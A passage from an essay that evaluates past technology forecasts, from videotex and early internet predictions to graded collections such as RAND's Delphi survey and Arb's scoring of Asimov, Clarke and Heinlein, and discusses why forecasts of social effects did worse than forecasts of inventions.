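Whether the forecast was right also depends on the meaning of "videotex". The study used the word for any system that brings electronic information into the home, which includes the internet. If the word means only the particular systems on trial in 1982, the forecast was wrong.

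| Forecast for the late 1990s | Direction | Size | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way services in 40% of homes | Right | Right | Right | Partly right, since people wanted such services but got them by another route |
| Much more work done at home | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Shopping from home by terminal | Right | Not given | Right | Right |
| Facts about a household's habits flowing out of the home | Right | Not given | Right | Right |
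| Families taking over much of the role of school and workplace | Right, but only just | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The study predicted that programmers, analysts and other "creative knowledge" workers would do much more of their work at home, free of office hours. It named the right occupations, but the share of Americans who usually worked at home rose only from 2.3 per cent in 1980 to 3.3 per cent in 2000. A pandemic caused the large increase in 2020, 38 years after the forecast instead of 16.

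Online shopping existed by 1998 but made up less than 1 per cent of American retail sales. Its share reached about 6 per cent in 2014 and 16 per cent in 2024. The researchers went too far when they imagined a home computer that would order two rolls of paper towels every week and shop around for the best price. When Pew Research Center reviewed the study in 2014, it listed this among the predictions that had not yet become common.

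The best prediction was about privacy. The researchers wrote that systems that brought information into the home would also send out information about "the preferences and behavior of its occupants". A two-way service has to collect some of this information, because it can't send a page without knowing which page the customer asked for. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton 1982) reports that the researchers also thought the speed of adoption would depend mainly on advertisers, whose money would keep prices down for users. Advertising did pay for most of the popular services on the web, and records of what people looked at made the advertising more valuable.

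The forecasts about family life were much weaker. The researchers expected families to decide on their children's electronic schooling and peer groups to form electronically instead of at school or work. Parents taught about 1.7 per cent of American children at home in 1999 and about 3 per cent in the early 2020s, often because they disliked the local schools. Teenagers did make friends online, but they still went to school together. The researchers correctly foresaw what a terminal could deliver, but they assumed that school was mainly a way of delivering it, when school also looks after children while their parents work.

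Its political forecasts failed too. It suggested that people would vote in regular referendums from home terminals, and that networks of voters might end the two-party system by backing hundreds of rival slates. It was more accurate about news, predicting bulletins tailored to each reader's interests that would no longer need to cover a range of subjects or be objective.

### Why people didn't want videotex

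Knight-Ridder, a newspaper company, launched a videotex service called Viewtron in Florida in 1983. Customers needed a $600 terminal that had no other use, and using it tied up both the television and the telephone. The company had planned an electronic newspaper, but customers mostly wanted to send messages and chat. Knight-Ridder closed Viewtron in 1986, after it and its partner had lost about $50 million. The French government gave videotex terminals away for free and had put five million into homes by 1990.

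Elton observes that people often misjudge whether the users of a new medium will want to make its content or receive it. Some early promoters of the telephone expected to use it to transmit concerts. The planners of videotex expected people to use it for reading, but users sent each other messages. Users had already shown this interest in messaging on the ARPANET, which its builders meant for sharing computers. Within a few years, email made up most of its traffic.

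Elton also explains why such forecasts are usually too high. Standard methods estimate how quickly a service will grow if it succeeds, without allowing for the chance that hardly anyone will want it. Suppose ten new services each have a one in five chance of reaching ten million homes and will otherwise fail. A forecaster who assumes success every time will predict a total of a hundred million subscriptions, but the average total would be twenty million. Asking experts in a technology may not help, because they often have a stake in its growth.

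### A database of predictions

Unusually many predictions survive from the early 1990s because Elon University and the Pew Internet Project collected more than four thousand made from 1990 to 1995. Each entry records who made the prediction, when, where and on what subject, and whether it is a direct quotation. According to ibiblio, the project began earlier in the life of its technology than Pool's study of the telephone did. Many of the forecasts therefore had only about ten years to come true.

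One entry from 1995 is Vinge's horizon claim, which nobody can yet judge right or wrong. In another from Elon University, the Harvard science-policy scholar Lewis Branscomb warned that the billions going into home shopping and television films would swamp the money for public services. Branscomb was right that commerce would dominate, and he had good reason to expect this, since companies spend where they expect to earn. But volunteers later built Wikipedia, one of the most useful public services on the internet, for very little money.

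The database contains no grades for its forecasts, and nobody seems to have published a score for the whole collection. Grading a random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about seven percentage points, if the graders could agree on what counted as success.

### Barlow's declaration

John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of a group that campaigned for freedom online, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996. He was angry about a new American law against indecent material on the internet. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather", and said internet users had no reason to fear their methods of enforcement, because people had no bodies online and so could not be coerced there.

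A week earlier, China's government had ordered all international internet traffic to pass through gateways it approved. It later blocked foreign sites and made domestic companies remove content it disliked. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi souvenirs. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its users were, but expert witnesses estimated that it could identify about 70 per cent of its French users from their connections. In 2011 Egypt's government cut off almost the whole country for five days by giving orders to a handful of internet providers.

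Barlow overlooked the equipment and companies that the internet depended on. A government that can't find a million users can still fine the firm that serves them, arrest its local manager or switch off a cable. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu made this argument in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), but it was already possible to make in 1996, because the network ran through buildings whose locations were known.

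He was partly right about enforcement. Governments have never stopped people from copying music and films, and criminals who extort money online often work safely from countries that won't hand them over. American judges also struck down most of the law that had provoked him, but they did so because it violated the constitution, not because the government could not enforce it.

### Stoll and Metcalfe

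The most famous dismissal came from Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used computer networks for two decades. In a February 1995 Newsweek article, *The Internet? Bah!*, he wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no computer network would change how government works.

Stoll argued that nobody edited or checked what people posted, so readers could not tell what to ignore. When he looked for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he got hundreds of files and spent fifteen minutes sorting through them. He said that open discussion had led to harassment and anonymous threats, and that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople to help customers. His local shopping mall, he said, did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

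Amazon began selling books online in July 1995. Weekday sales of American newspapers fell from about 58 million copies in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022. Quartz says Stoll's error was to treat the internet of 1995 as finished. That criticism is fair for problems somebody could make money by solving, such as payment and search. Stoll later admitted that few of his mistakes had been "as public as my 1995 howler".

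The claim about teachers has held up well, although Quartz also counts it as wrong. American schools taught online for much of 2020 and 2021, and Dan Goldhaber and colleagues found that pupils in poorer areas fell furthest behind where online teaching lasted longest. Stoll's complaints about false information, harassment and loneliness have held up too. He was right about many of the internet's faults, but he wrongly assumed that people would refuse to use it because of them.

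Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers in an office, made a more precise forecast. In December 1995 he wrote in the magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. He expected traffic to outgrow the network's capacity, telephone monopolies to be slow to add more, security failures to drive users away, and investors to leave once they noticed that nobody was making a profit.

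In August 1996 America Online cut off its six million customers for 19 hours, but the internet as a whole kept working. In 1997 Metcalfe blended his column predicting its collapse with water and swallowed it in front of an audience. He had reasoned from costs and capacity, as good forecasters often do, but had considered only the strain that rising traffic put on the network. The traffic also gave companies a reason to lay more cable. They laid far too much, and many went bankrupt after 2000. Investors did flee, as Metcalfe had predicted, but only after the cables had been laid.

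The number of internet users rose from about 14 million in 1993 to 361 million in 2000. Quartz argues that the successful forecasters of the time understood the technology and reasoned from its direction. Its best example is Bill Gates, who in 1995 described a pocket computer with messages, maps and photographs, twelve years before the iPhone. But it also reports that forecasters who followed the same kind of trend expected virtual-reality headsets to be common by about 2000. Trends in computing power can show that a device will be possible, but not that people will want to wear it.

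### Village or Balkans

Many people in the 1990s expected the internet to bring humanity together. In *Electronic Communities* (1996), the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson argued that it could equally well divide people into "cyberbalkans", and they built a model to show when each would happen. In the model, each person has time for only a limited number of contacts, chosen from everyone within reach. Better communication puts more people within reach but doesn't give anyone time for more contacts.

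Suppose everyone has time for ten friends. In a remote village, the only ten people available are eight farmers and two musicians. A musician who would prefer to know only musicians befriends the eight farmers too. Once the village is online, that musician can have ten musicians as friends, and a villager who would like an even mixture can have five musicians instead of two. The internet therefore divides people who want a narrower circle than their neighbourhood offers and connects people who want a broader one.

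The scarcity of attention that Simon described matters as much as the preference, because it forces the musician to choose. With time for a thousand friends, the musician could add hundreds of musicians and still keep the eight farmers.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson argued that a physicist may talk to a chemist down the corridor because no one in the same specialty works nearby, and may stop once the internet makes every specialist in the world easy to reach. Work within each field could speed up, but science could lose some ideas that come from crossing between fields. They didn't say which outcome would prevail and stressed that neither was inevitable. Their forecast depended on people's preferences, so testing it means finding out what people wanted and whom they then met.

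### What the experiments found

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro did an early test of whether the internet was dividing conservatives from liberals, using American data from 2009. They measured the conservative share of each news source's audience, then compared the average share for the sources conservatives used with the average for the sources liberals used. The gap was 7.5 percentage points for online news and 10.4 for national newspapers. It was much larger among friends and relatives. Most people online read a few large sites with mixed audiences, so the internet had not yet divided the two groups much.

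By 2020 this had changed. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) analysed the political news that 208 million American adults could see or did see on Facebook during that year's election campaign. They found that audiences were highly segregated and that almost only conservatives used one group of sources. This looks more like the village musician's choice, although Facebook's software partly determined what people saw.

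*Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, was one of four papers that appeared together in July 2023 from a project in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. For three months, the researchers reduced the posts that about 23,000 consenting users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third. The users saw more from other sources and less uncivil language. There was no detectable change in eight measures of their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other side.

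Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds, which software arranges to hold users' interest, with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The more than 20,000 participants on each platform spent much less time there and saw more political posts, but they became neither more nor less polarised. In a separate test, Facebook users who were not shown reshared posts knew less about the news, but their opinions stayed much the same.

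These results are strong evidence about changing one person's feed for three months, but they can't show the effect of changing everyone's for fifteen years, because politicians, newspapers and friends all adapt to a medium that everyone uses. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed was probably less harmful than usual.

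Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democracy up or down the feeds of about 1,250 users. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on some issues to the right. Turning the algorithm off did not move them back, partly because users kept following accounts they had started following while it was on. This may help explain why Guess and colleagues saw no change when they turned off Facebook's algorithm.

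The hostility of the posts may therefore matter more than whether people hear from the other side, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model leaves hostility out. The internet is also unlikely to be the main cause of political division in America. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown fastest among Americans over 65, who used the internet least. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson were right that easier contact could separate people into groups, but it is much less certain that this separation made them hate one another.

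### The death of distance

Forecasters had expected electricity to empty the cities, and in the 1990s many writers predicted the same of the internet. The American writer George Gilder called big cities "leftover baggage from the industrial era" in 1995. The journalist Frances Cairncross named the idea in *The Death of Distance* (1997), which predicted that distance would no longer determine the cost of communicating. She was right about that, since a video call to another continent now costs almost nothing extra.

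Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser argued in 1998 that cheap communication could make it more valuable to live in a city rather than less. It replaces some meetings, but it also lets people keep up more relationships, and these could lead to enough new meetings to outweigh the ones lost. They noted that people made many of their telephone calls to others who lived nearby.

For the next twenty years the evidence mostly favoured them. New York City grew from 7.3 million people in 1990 to 8.8 million in 2020. The companies that built the internet's main services clustered around San Francisco, where land was among the most expensive in the country. Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head (2008) combined 1,467 estimates of how distance affects trade between countries and found that a 10 per cent increase in distance went with about 9 per cent less trade. The effect had not weakened since the middle of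 the twentieth century.

Distance did come to matter less for some kinds of work. India's exports of software and related services grew from under $1 billion a year in the mid-1990s to nearly $200 billion in 2023. But many of the programmers went to Bangalore rather than spreading out across the countryside, and the city's population doubled between 1991 and 2011.

The pandemic of 2020 tested the forecasts about working from home. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked about 7 per cent of paid days at home in 2019, over 60 per cent in May 2020, and more than a quarter in 2023. The technology hardly changed between 2019 and 2020. One person working at home misses what happens in the office, but when everybody does it, meetings move online and employers find out which jobs can be done from home.

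New York lost more than 400,000 residents between April 2020 and the middle of 2022. Arjun Ramani and Bloom found that people leaving the centres of large American cities mostly moved to the suburbs of the same cities. This makes sense if they still had to go to the office sometimes. Someone who goes in twice a week instead of five times can live much further out, because two round trips of two and a half hours take as long as five of one hour, but few can live anywhere they like. New York's population was growing again by 2024, though many offices in city centres stayed half empty.

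A modest forecast from 1991 fits this outcome better than any of the grand ones. Carey reported a survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of workers wanted to work only at home, while between 24 and 46 per cent wanted to divide their time between home and the office. He concluded that the demand would come from professionals who did some of their work at home. Elton argued in the same book that surveys of potential users were useless for predicting demand. That may be true of a device nobody has tried, but office workers in 1991 already knew what days at home and at the office were like.

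## What large counts of old forecasts show

Many of the forecasts in the five cases survive because somebody later found them striking, so they may not be typical. Several researchers have tried to avoid this hindsight selection by grading hundreds of forecasts at once, including the dull ones.

### Wise's 1,556 predictions

Wise, a historian, compared predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940, as the telephone, electric power and the car spread, with what had happened by the mid-1970s. According to Armstrong's *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), the sample contained 1,556 published predictions, which covered social, economic and political changes as well as technical ones. A sample that large must include predictions that never became famous, whether right or wrong.

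Wise counted a prediction as a success if it had come true or was still on the way to coming true. This was generous, since some were more than eighty years old by then, but fewer than half succeeded.

In Wise's sample, predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The difference was statistically significant, but it may have been small. If the sample had been split into equal halves, a gap of about five percentage points would have been enough to reach significance. Even a small gap counts against the strong horizon claim, which implies that no kind of forecast should be more accurate than any other.

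The weak link that Wise found between expertise and accuracy applied at best to general technical knowledge, and knowledge of the particular field made no difference. Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, read the same study as showing a slight advantage for people in the relevant field. Armstrong's own advice was "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert," because he had reviewed the evidence and concluded that a little expertise helps and more adds almost nothing.

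That advice goes too far for technology. Much of Armstrong's evidence came from psychology and the stock market. One study checked 90 forecasts of market changes by an editor of the *Wall Street Journal* and found 45 right and 45 wrong. Share prices already reflect most of what experts know, so expertise adds little to forecasts of them. But an engineer's knowledge of what a telephone line can carry can still improve a forecast about telephones. Pool's finding that the best telephone forecasters worked in the business may therefore hold for that industry but not for technology in general.

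More surprisingly, Wise also found that predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. People rarely publish a prediction that nothing much will happen unless others are already talking about a change, so such predictions are less safe than they might seem. Preece, for instance, gave his opinion of the telephone when a committee asked for it.

### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

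In 1967 Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight people with scientific and industrial experience separately marked each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurdity). About 45 forecasts passed, which required an average mark of 2 or lower.

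The panel's favourite forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Its least favourite included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright then sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, while no other field did better than about 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to the field's machines getting steadily cheaper and more capable both before and after 1967. Once costs start falling, they also keep falling for a while, because cheaper parts let more people experiment and find new uses.

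When a trend is this steady, a forecast can be right even if the forecaster misjudges the rate. Suppose a calculation costs $1,000 in 1967 and the price halves every two years. By 2000 it costs about one cent. A forecaster who wrongly thinks each halving takes three years will expect a price of 49 cents, nearly fifty times too high, but will still correctly predict that every office can afford a computer. Kahn and Wiener had no such trend to follow for hibernation, because nobody had yet made a person hibernate for even an hour.

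The explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the results, and lasting trends are easier to recognise in hindsight. The fields were also small, averaging 11 forecasts each, so marking a few forecasts differently could change a field's percentage considerably.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, but fewer than half of the items came true in time. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They described these as even bets "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the main list more than 83 per cent likely.

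### Asking 82 experts

Three years earlier, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force, had tried to improve on individual forecasts by combining those of many experts. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts and got answers from 82, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Separate panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

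Each panel answered four questionnaires, roughly two months apart. Between rounds the experts learned what the others had said and could revise their answers. This procedure, called the Delphi method, kept them from meeting so that nobody would give way to the most persuasive member.

In one question, Gordon and Helmer asked experts when scientists would gain chemical control over heredity. The middle half of the first answers ran from 1982 to 2033, with a median of 1993. In the next round, the middle half ran from 1989 to 2015, with a median of 2000. Gordon and Helmer had also made the question more precise between rounds, so they couldn't tell whether the answers converged because the experts had learned from one another or because they understood the question better. The second median looks good now, because in 2000 doctors in Paris reported the first lasting success of gene therapy against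 an inherited disease.

Most of the survey did much worse. A later study graded 61 of its forecasts and found 11 right. In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, Sackman (1974) called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Experts who see one another's answers may come to agree without becoming more accurate.

*Asking the wrong questions*, an essay by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, points out that the automation panel expected hard problems to be solved before easy ones. The experts expected household robots, automatic doctors and machine translation by 1990, but thought sending a newspaper electronically to homes might take until 2020. Their list did not include mobile phones, the internet or general-purpose computing.

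Kahn and Wiener were writing in the same decade, and falling costs explain why they did well in forecasting that computing would be cheap and common. The RAND panel had to forecast which tasks computers would be able to do first, and the price of a calculation is little help with that. In 1964 nobody knew that recognising a dirty plate would be harder for a machine than storing a newspaper.

### Long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy

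The engineer Carie Mullins's team graded the RAND survey in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. The team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including United Nations projections, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. They could check 435, and about 35 per cent of these were successes.

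A forecast counted as correct if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the expected wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range.

Mullins's test is much stricter than one that accepts any actual wait between half and twice the forecast wait. Five of the six forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb pass the looser test, but only Langmuir's and the Interim Committee's would pass Mullins's. The forecast by Franck's committee would fail by about three weeks.

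Mullins reports that success rates did not fall as forecasts reached further ahead. They were 34 per cent for forecasts of exactly ten years, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent for more than 20. But the 30 per cent rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of 18, so similar success rates mean that the typical error, measured in years, grew with the length of the forecast. The results are therefore compatible with the weak horizon claim, which implies that forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. The study also left out forecasts shorter than ten years. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) included them and found them more accurate than longer ones.

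Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is weak evidence about experts in general because it comes only from the RAND survey.

Open Philanthropy was itself disappointed with the study, and in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* it advises readers not to draw major conclusions from it. One problem is that the graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. That works for inventions, but an unemployment rate can reach the same figure many times.

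Many old forecasts are also too vague to grade. The RAND panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" by about 1975 without saying how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. The survey's prediction of a central data store with "wide access" could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

### Karnofsky and Luu

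Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, took a simpler approach and asked Arb Research, a small company, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because they were famous for entertaining stories, not for being right. Arb used only their non-fiction and searched 475 files, about a third of what they had written.

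Karnofsky concluded that Asimov looked impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and that the overall record was "fine". In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) gave Arb's own verdict that the writers had been neither great nor terrible.

The software engineer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. Working from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, Luu rated 7 per cent of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as accurate, 3 per cent of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10 per cent of the business speaker Patrick Dixon's. A business partner of Kurzweil's had credited him with 86 per cent. Most of the others on the list had made too few predictions that anyone could yet check.

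Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. People become known as futurists partly by predicting dramatic change, so a list of them will include many who predicted too much. Karnofsky's choice of the Big Three science-fiction writers may have the opposite bias, since a writer whose ideas soon looked silly might not have stayed in that group.

The results also depend on how near misses are counted. Karnofsky left ambiguous forecasts and near misses out of the percentages, while Luu argued that near misses should count as misses.

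| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right if the last group is left out | Share right if it counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Each score drops several points under the harsher count, but even Heinlein still scores well above Luu's futurists. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of people and how strictly the graders read each sentence.

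Clarke predicted in 1964 that in perhaps fifty years a man could do business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well as" from London. Karnofsky counts this as right, assuming Clarke meant something like a business call. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. Companies were still paying very high rents for London offices in 2014, which they would not have done if Bali had served just as well.

Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, because aircraft have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control from the ground, and Arb changed the mark to ambiguous. The reader still thought it should be marked wrong, which seems correct, because human controllers and pilots do this work.

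Luu would have refused to grade some forecasts that Arb marked as right, such as Asimov's remark that society "may well" make full use of the computer's power to encourage creativity. This is a good objection, because that remark would be true whatever happened. A forecaster who only said what "may" happen could be marked right every time without having ruled anything out.

The same marks can also give different results depending on how they are combined. Volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, and 12 per cent of all the marks they gave were "true". Luu instead averaged the marks for each forecast and found that only three forecasts, or 3 per cent, rounded to "true". Averaging is a severe test, because if two graders out of three call a forecast true and the third calls it false, the average is only "weakly true".

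In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to grade predictions from one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same grade as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and its grades were generally harsher.

Karnofsky and Luu asked partly different questions. Luu asked how often predictions were true as written, while Karnofsky asked whether the forecasters had foreseen anything useful, and gave credit for forecasts that were roughly right and not obvious. Karnofsky's question is a better test of whether the future is unknowable, but answering it requires a way to tell which forecasts were obvious.

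### Why a percentage is not enough

Suppose there are 100 new inventions, and ten of them will be in common use twenty years later. A timid forecaster says that none will catch on, and is right 90 times out of 100. A bolder forecaster picks 20 likely successes, including eight of the ten that do catch on. The bolder forecaster is wrong about 12 inventions that fail and two that succeed, and so is right 86 times out of 100.

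The timid forecaster scores higher, but the forecasts are useless. An investor who followed the bold forecaster would have backed eight of the ten winners.

Most old predictions say that something will happen, so a historian who searched the newspapers would probably find only the bold forecaster's 20 picks. Eight of these came true, a success rate of 40 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent that picking at random would have given. But if half of all the inventions had caught on, 40 per cent would have been worse than guessing at random. Wise's "fewer than half" and Albright's 45 per cent are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often a random guess would have been right.

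Using probabilities solves part of the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the timid forecaster gives every invention a 10 per cent chance, while the bold one gives the 20 favourites 40 per cent and the others 2.5 per cent.

| Forecaster | Right out of 100, saying only yes or no | Brier score |
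|---|---|---|
| Timid | 90 | 0.090 |
| Bold | 86 | 0.068 |

The bold forecaster now comes out ahead. But few forecasters before the late twentieth century gave probabilities. The RAND panel did, putting the chance of another major war at 10 per cent within ten years and 25 per cent within 25 years. Another solution is to ask two groups the same questions, as Tetlock did with specialists and generalists.

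Arb tried to measure difficulty directly by having graders rate each forecast from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for a "prescient" forecast with no trend to go on. If these ratings worked, the hardest forecasts should have failed more often. Heinlein's did, with only one success in 17. But Asimov got 48 per cent of his difficult forecasts right, compared with 44 per cent overall, and Clarke got 58 per cent right, compared with 47 per cent overall.

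The graders knew what had happened, which may have made them more willing to call a forecast difficult if it had come true. This is more likely than the other possible explanation, that Asimov and Clarke thought hardest about their boldest claims. The word "prescient" makes the graders' mistake easy to make, because it usually describes forecasts that came true. It would have been fairer to ask people in 1964 how likely each forecast seemed.

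### Inventions and their effects

Most of these counts offer little evidence about forecasts of social effects. Albright's panel graded only technical innovations. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 76 per cent for forecasts about guns, missiles and electronic warfare. The RAND survey mentioned serious social upheaval from automation, but only as a possibility, which nobody can grade as right or wrong.

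In Mullins's sample, forecasts about population did best, with 56 right out of 135. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Forecasts about the economy did worst, with 17 right out of 91, and those about technology were in between, with 47 out of 128. Although the sample included many forecasts about society, few were about what a particular technology would do to people.

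Apart from Wise's study, Arb's figures are the best evidence on that question. Arb's graders separated forecasts of what technology would be able to do from forecasts of how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all forecasts and for the purely technical ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives the results for the rest.

| Writer | What technology could do | How it would interact with the economy or culture |
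|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

All three writers did worse on effects than on inventions. Excluding ambiguous forecasts, they got 51 per cent of the technical ones right and 35 per cent of the others. Wise found the same pattern among different people in an earlier period. Part of the gap may come from grading, because it is easier to check whether a robot has landed on Mars than whether machines have changed how people spend their time. But Arb's graders could mark unclear forecasts as ambiguous, so grading probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

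Evans's essay gives the example of his grandfather, the science-fiction writer Will Jenkins. Jenkins published a story in 1946 about a worldwide network of computers that answered people's questions at home, but in the 1950s he could not understand why his daughter wanted a job.

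## Which kinds of prediction held across the cases

Forecasters in the five cases also predicted inventions better than their effects, but some effects were much easier to foresee than others. In the table, "good" means most forecasts got the direction right and gave roughly the right reason, and "few" means there were too few forecasts to grade. A forecast that fits two rows counts in both.

| Kind of forecast | Telephone | Electricity | Car | Nuclear energy | Internet |
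|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Mixed; builders did best | Good on spread, poor on dates | Good, though often too early | Poor; too many bomb states and reactors | Mixed; mostly too early |
| Direct effects | Good | Good | Good, except on noise | Good on bombs, poor on cheap power | Good |
| Structural predictions | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good on the arms race, poor on the spread of bombs | Mixed |
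| Political outcomes | Poor | Poor, except on monopoly | Few | Mixed | Poor |
| Harms | Mixed | Few | Poor on scale | Mixed | Good |
| Moral improvement | Poor | Poor | Poor | Untested | Poor |

These grades were made with hindsight, and another grader doing the same could easily move half of them up or down a step. The grades would have to change by much more than that for predictions of moral improvement to score the same as predictions of direct effects.

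The grades vary most for predictions of harm. People foresaw harms that a single user could suffer, such as an operator listening to a call or a stranger sending threats, but they mostly missed harms that depended on millions of users, such as smog and traffic jams, because someone watching one petrol car on an empty road would see almost no sign of either.

Political effects were hard to forecast because people who understood a machine equally well drew opposite conclusions from it. Charles Steinmetz, a leading engineer at General Electric, argued that electric current would drive socialism as steam had driven capitalism, according to Cabinet (2006). *Power Politics*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Henry Adams, who looked at the same dynamos and wrote of a "consolidation of force" that created monopolies. Pinchot hoped electricity would help small towns thrive. Knowing how a dynamo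 worked did not help anyone choose between these forecasts, because it could supply a state ministry, a monopoly or a village.

### One strong pressure

One hypothesis is that structural predictions held where a single strong pressure acted on everyone, and failed where the technology allowed opposite outcomes and existing interests determined which one occurred. Ten structural predictions from the five cases provide a rough test of this hypothesis.

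| Structural prediction | Did one pressure seem to dominate? | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges would replace private telephone lines | Yes, the number of lines needed | Yes |
| Faster travel would spread homes outwards | Yes, travel time | Yes |
| Rivals would race to match the American bomb | Yes, fear of attack | Yes |
| More information would make attention scarce | Yes, the length of the day | Yes |
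| Most countries able to build a bomb would do so | Yes, fear of attack | No |
| Traffic would make the internet collapse in 1996 | Yes, limited capacity | No |
| Electric power would move factories to the country | No | Not for a generation, and then to suburbs |
| Cars would relieve congestion | No | No |
| Cheap communication would empty the big cities | No | No |
| Private power companies would merge into a monopoly | No | Largely |

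Four of the six predictions with a dominant pressure held, compared with one of the other four. This is weak support, because randomly shuffling the ten outcomes would produce a split at least this favourable about 26 per cent of the time. It is also easy to judge a pressure dominant once you know that it prevailed.

### Why families moved and factories stayed

The prediction that electricity would empty the industrial city is the most instructive failure, because it was as structural as Wells's forecast of the suburbs and its physics was correct. But electric power only removed an obstacle to moving factories, without giving their owners a reason to move them.

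Suppose moving to a village would save a manufacturer $1,000 a year in rent. It would also add $2,000 to the cost of power, because a small steam engine wastes fuel, and $3,000 to the cost of haulage, repairs and finding skilled workers. The manufacturer would lose $4,000 a year by moving. A power line would remove the extra $2,000 for power, but the manufacturer would still lose $2,000 a year. If lorries and workers' cars later cut the $3,000 to $500, the manufacturer would gain $500 a year by moving.

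Wells weighed the forces on both sides, unlike the people who predicted electricity's effects, but his subject was also easier. A family can move to a suburb even if its friends stay in town. A factory needs suppliers and workers nearby, so each owner had a reason to stay as long as the others did.

Existing interests also helped to keep business in the centre. *Towers of Concentration, Lines of Growth* describes how American telephone companies worked closely with city governments and relied on zoning to plan their networks. Downtown business districts boomed and became congested as a result, and rival districts grew up further out. These interests may have delayed the move outwards more than they prevented it.

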